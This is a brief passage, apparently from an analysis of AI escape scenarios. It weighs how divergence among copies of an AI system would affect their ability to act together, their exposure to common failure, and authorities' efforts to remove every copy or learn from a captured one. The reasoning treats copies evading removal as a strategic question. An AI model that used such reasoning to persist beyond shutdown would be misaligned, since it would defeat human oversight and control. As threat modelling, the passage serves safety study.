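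If the copies diverged, they would be less able to act together but also less likely to all fail from the same cause. Divergence could therefore help authorities who were mainly worried about coordinated action, but hurt those who were mainly worried about removing every copy. Investigators would also learn less about the other copies from studying a captured one.
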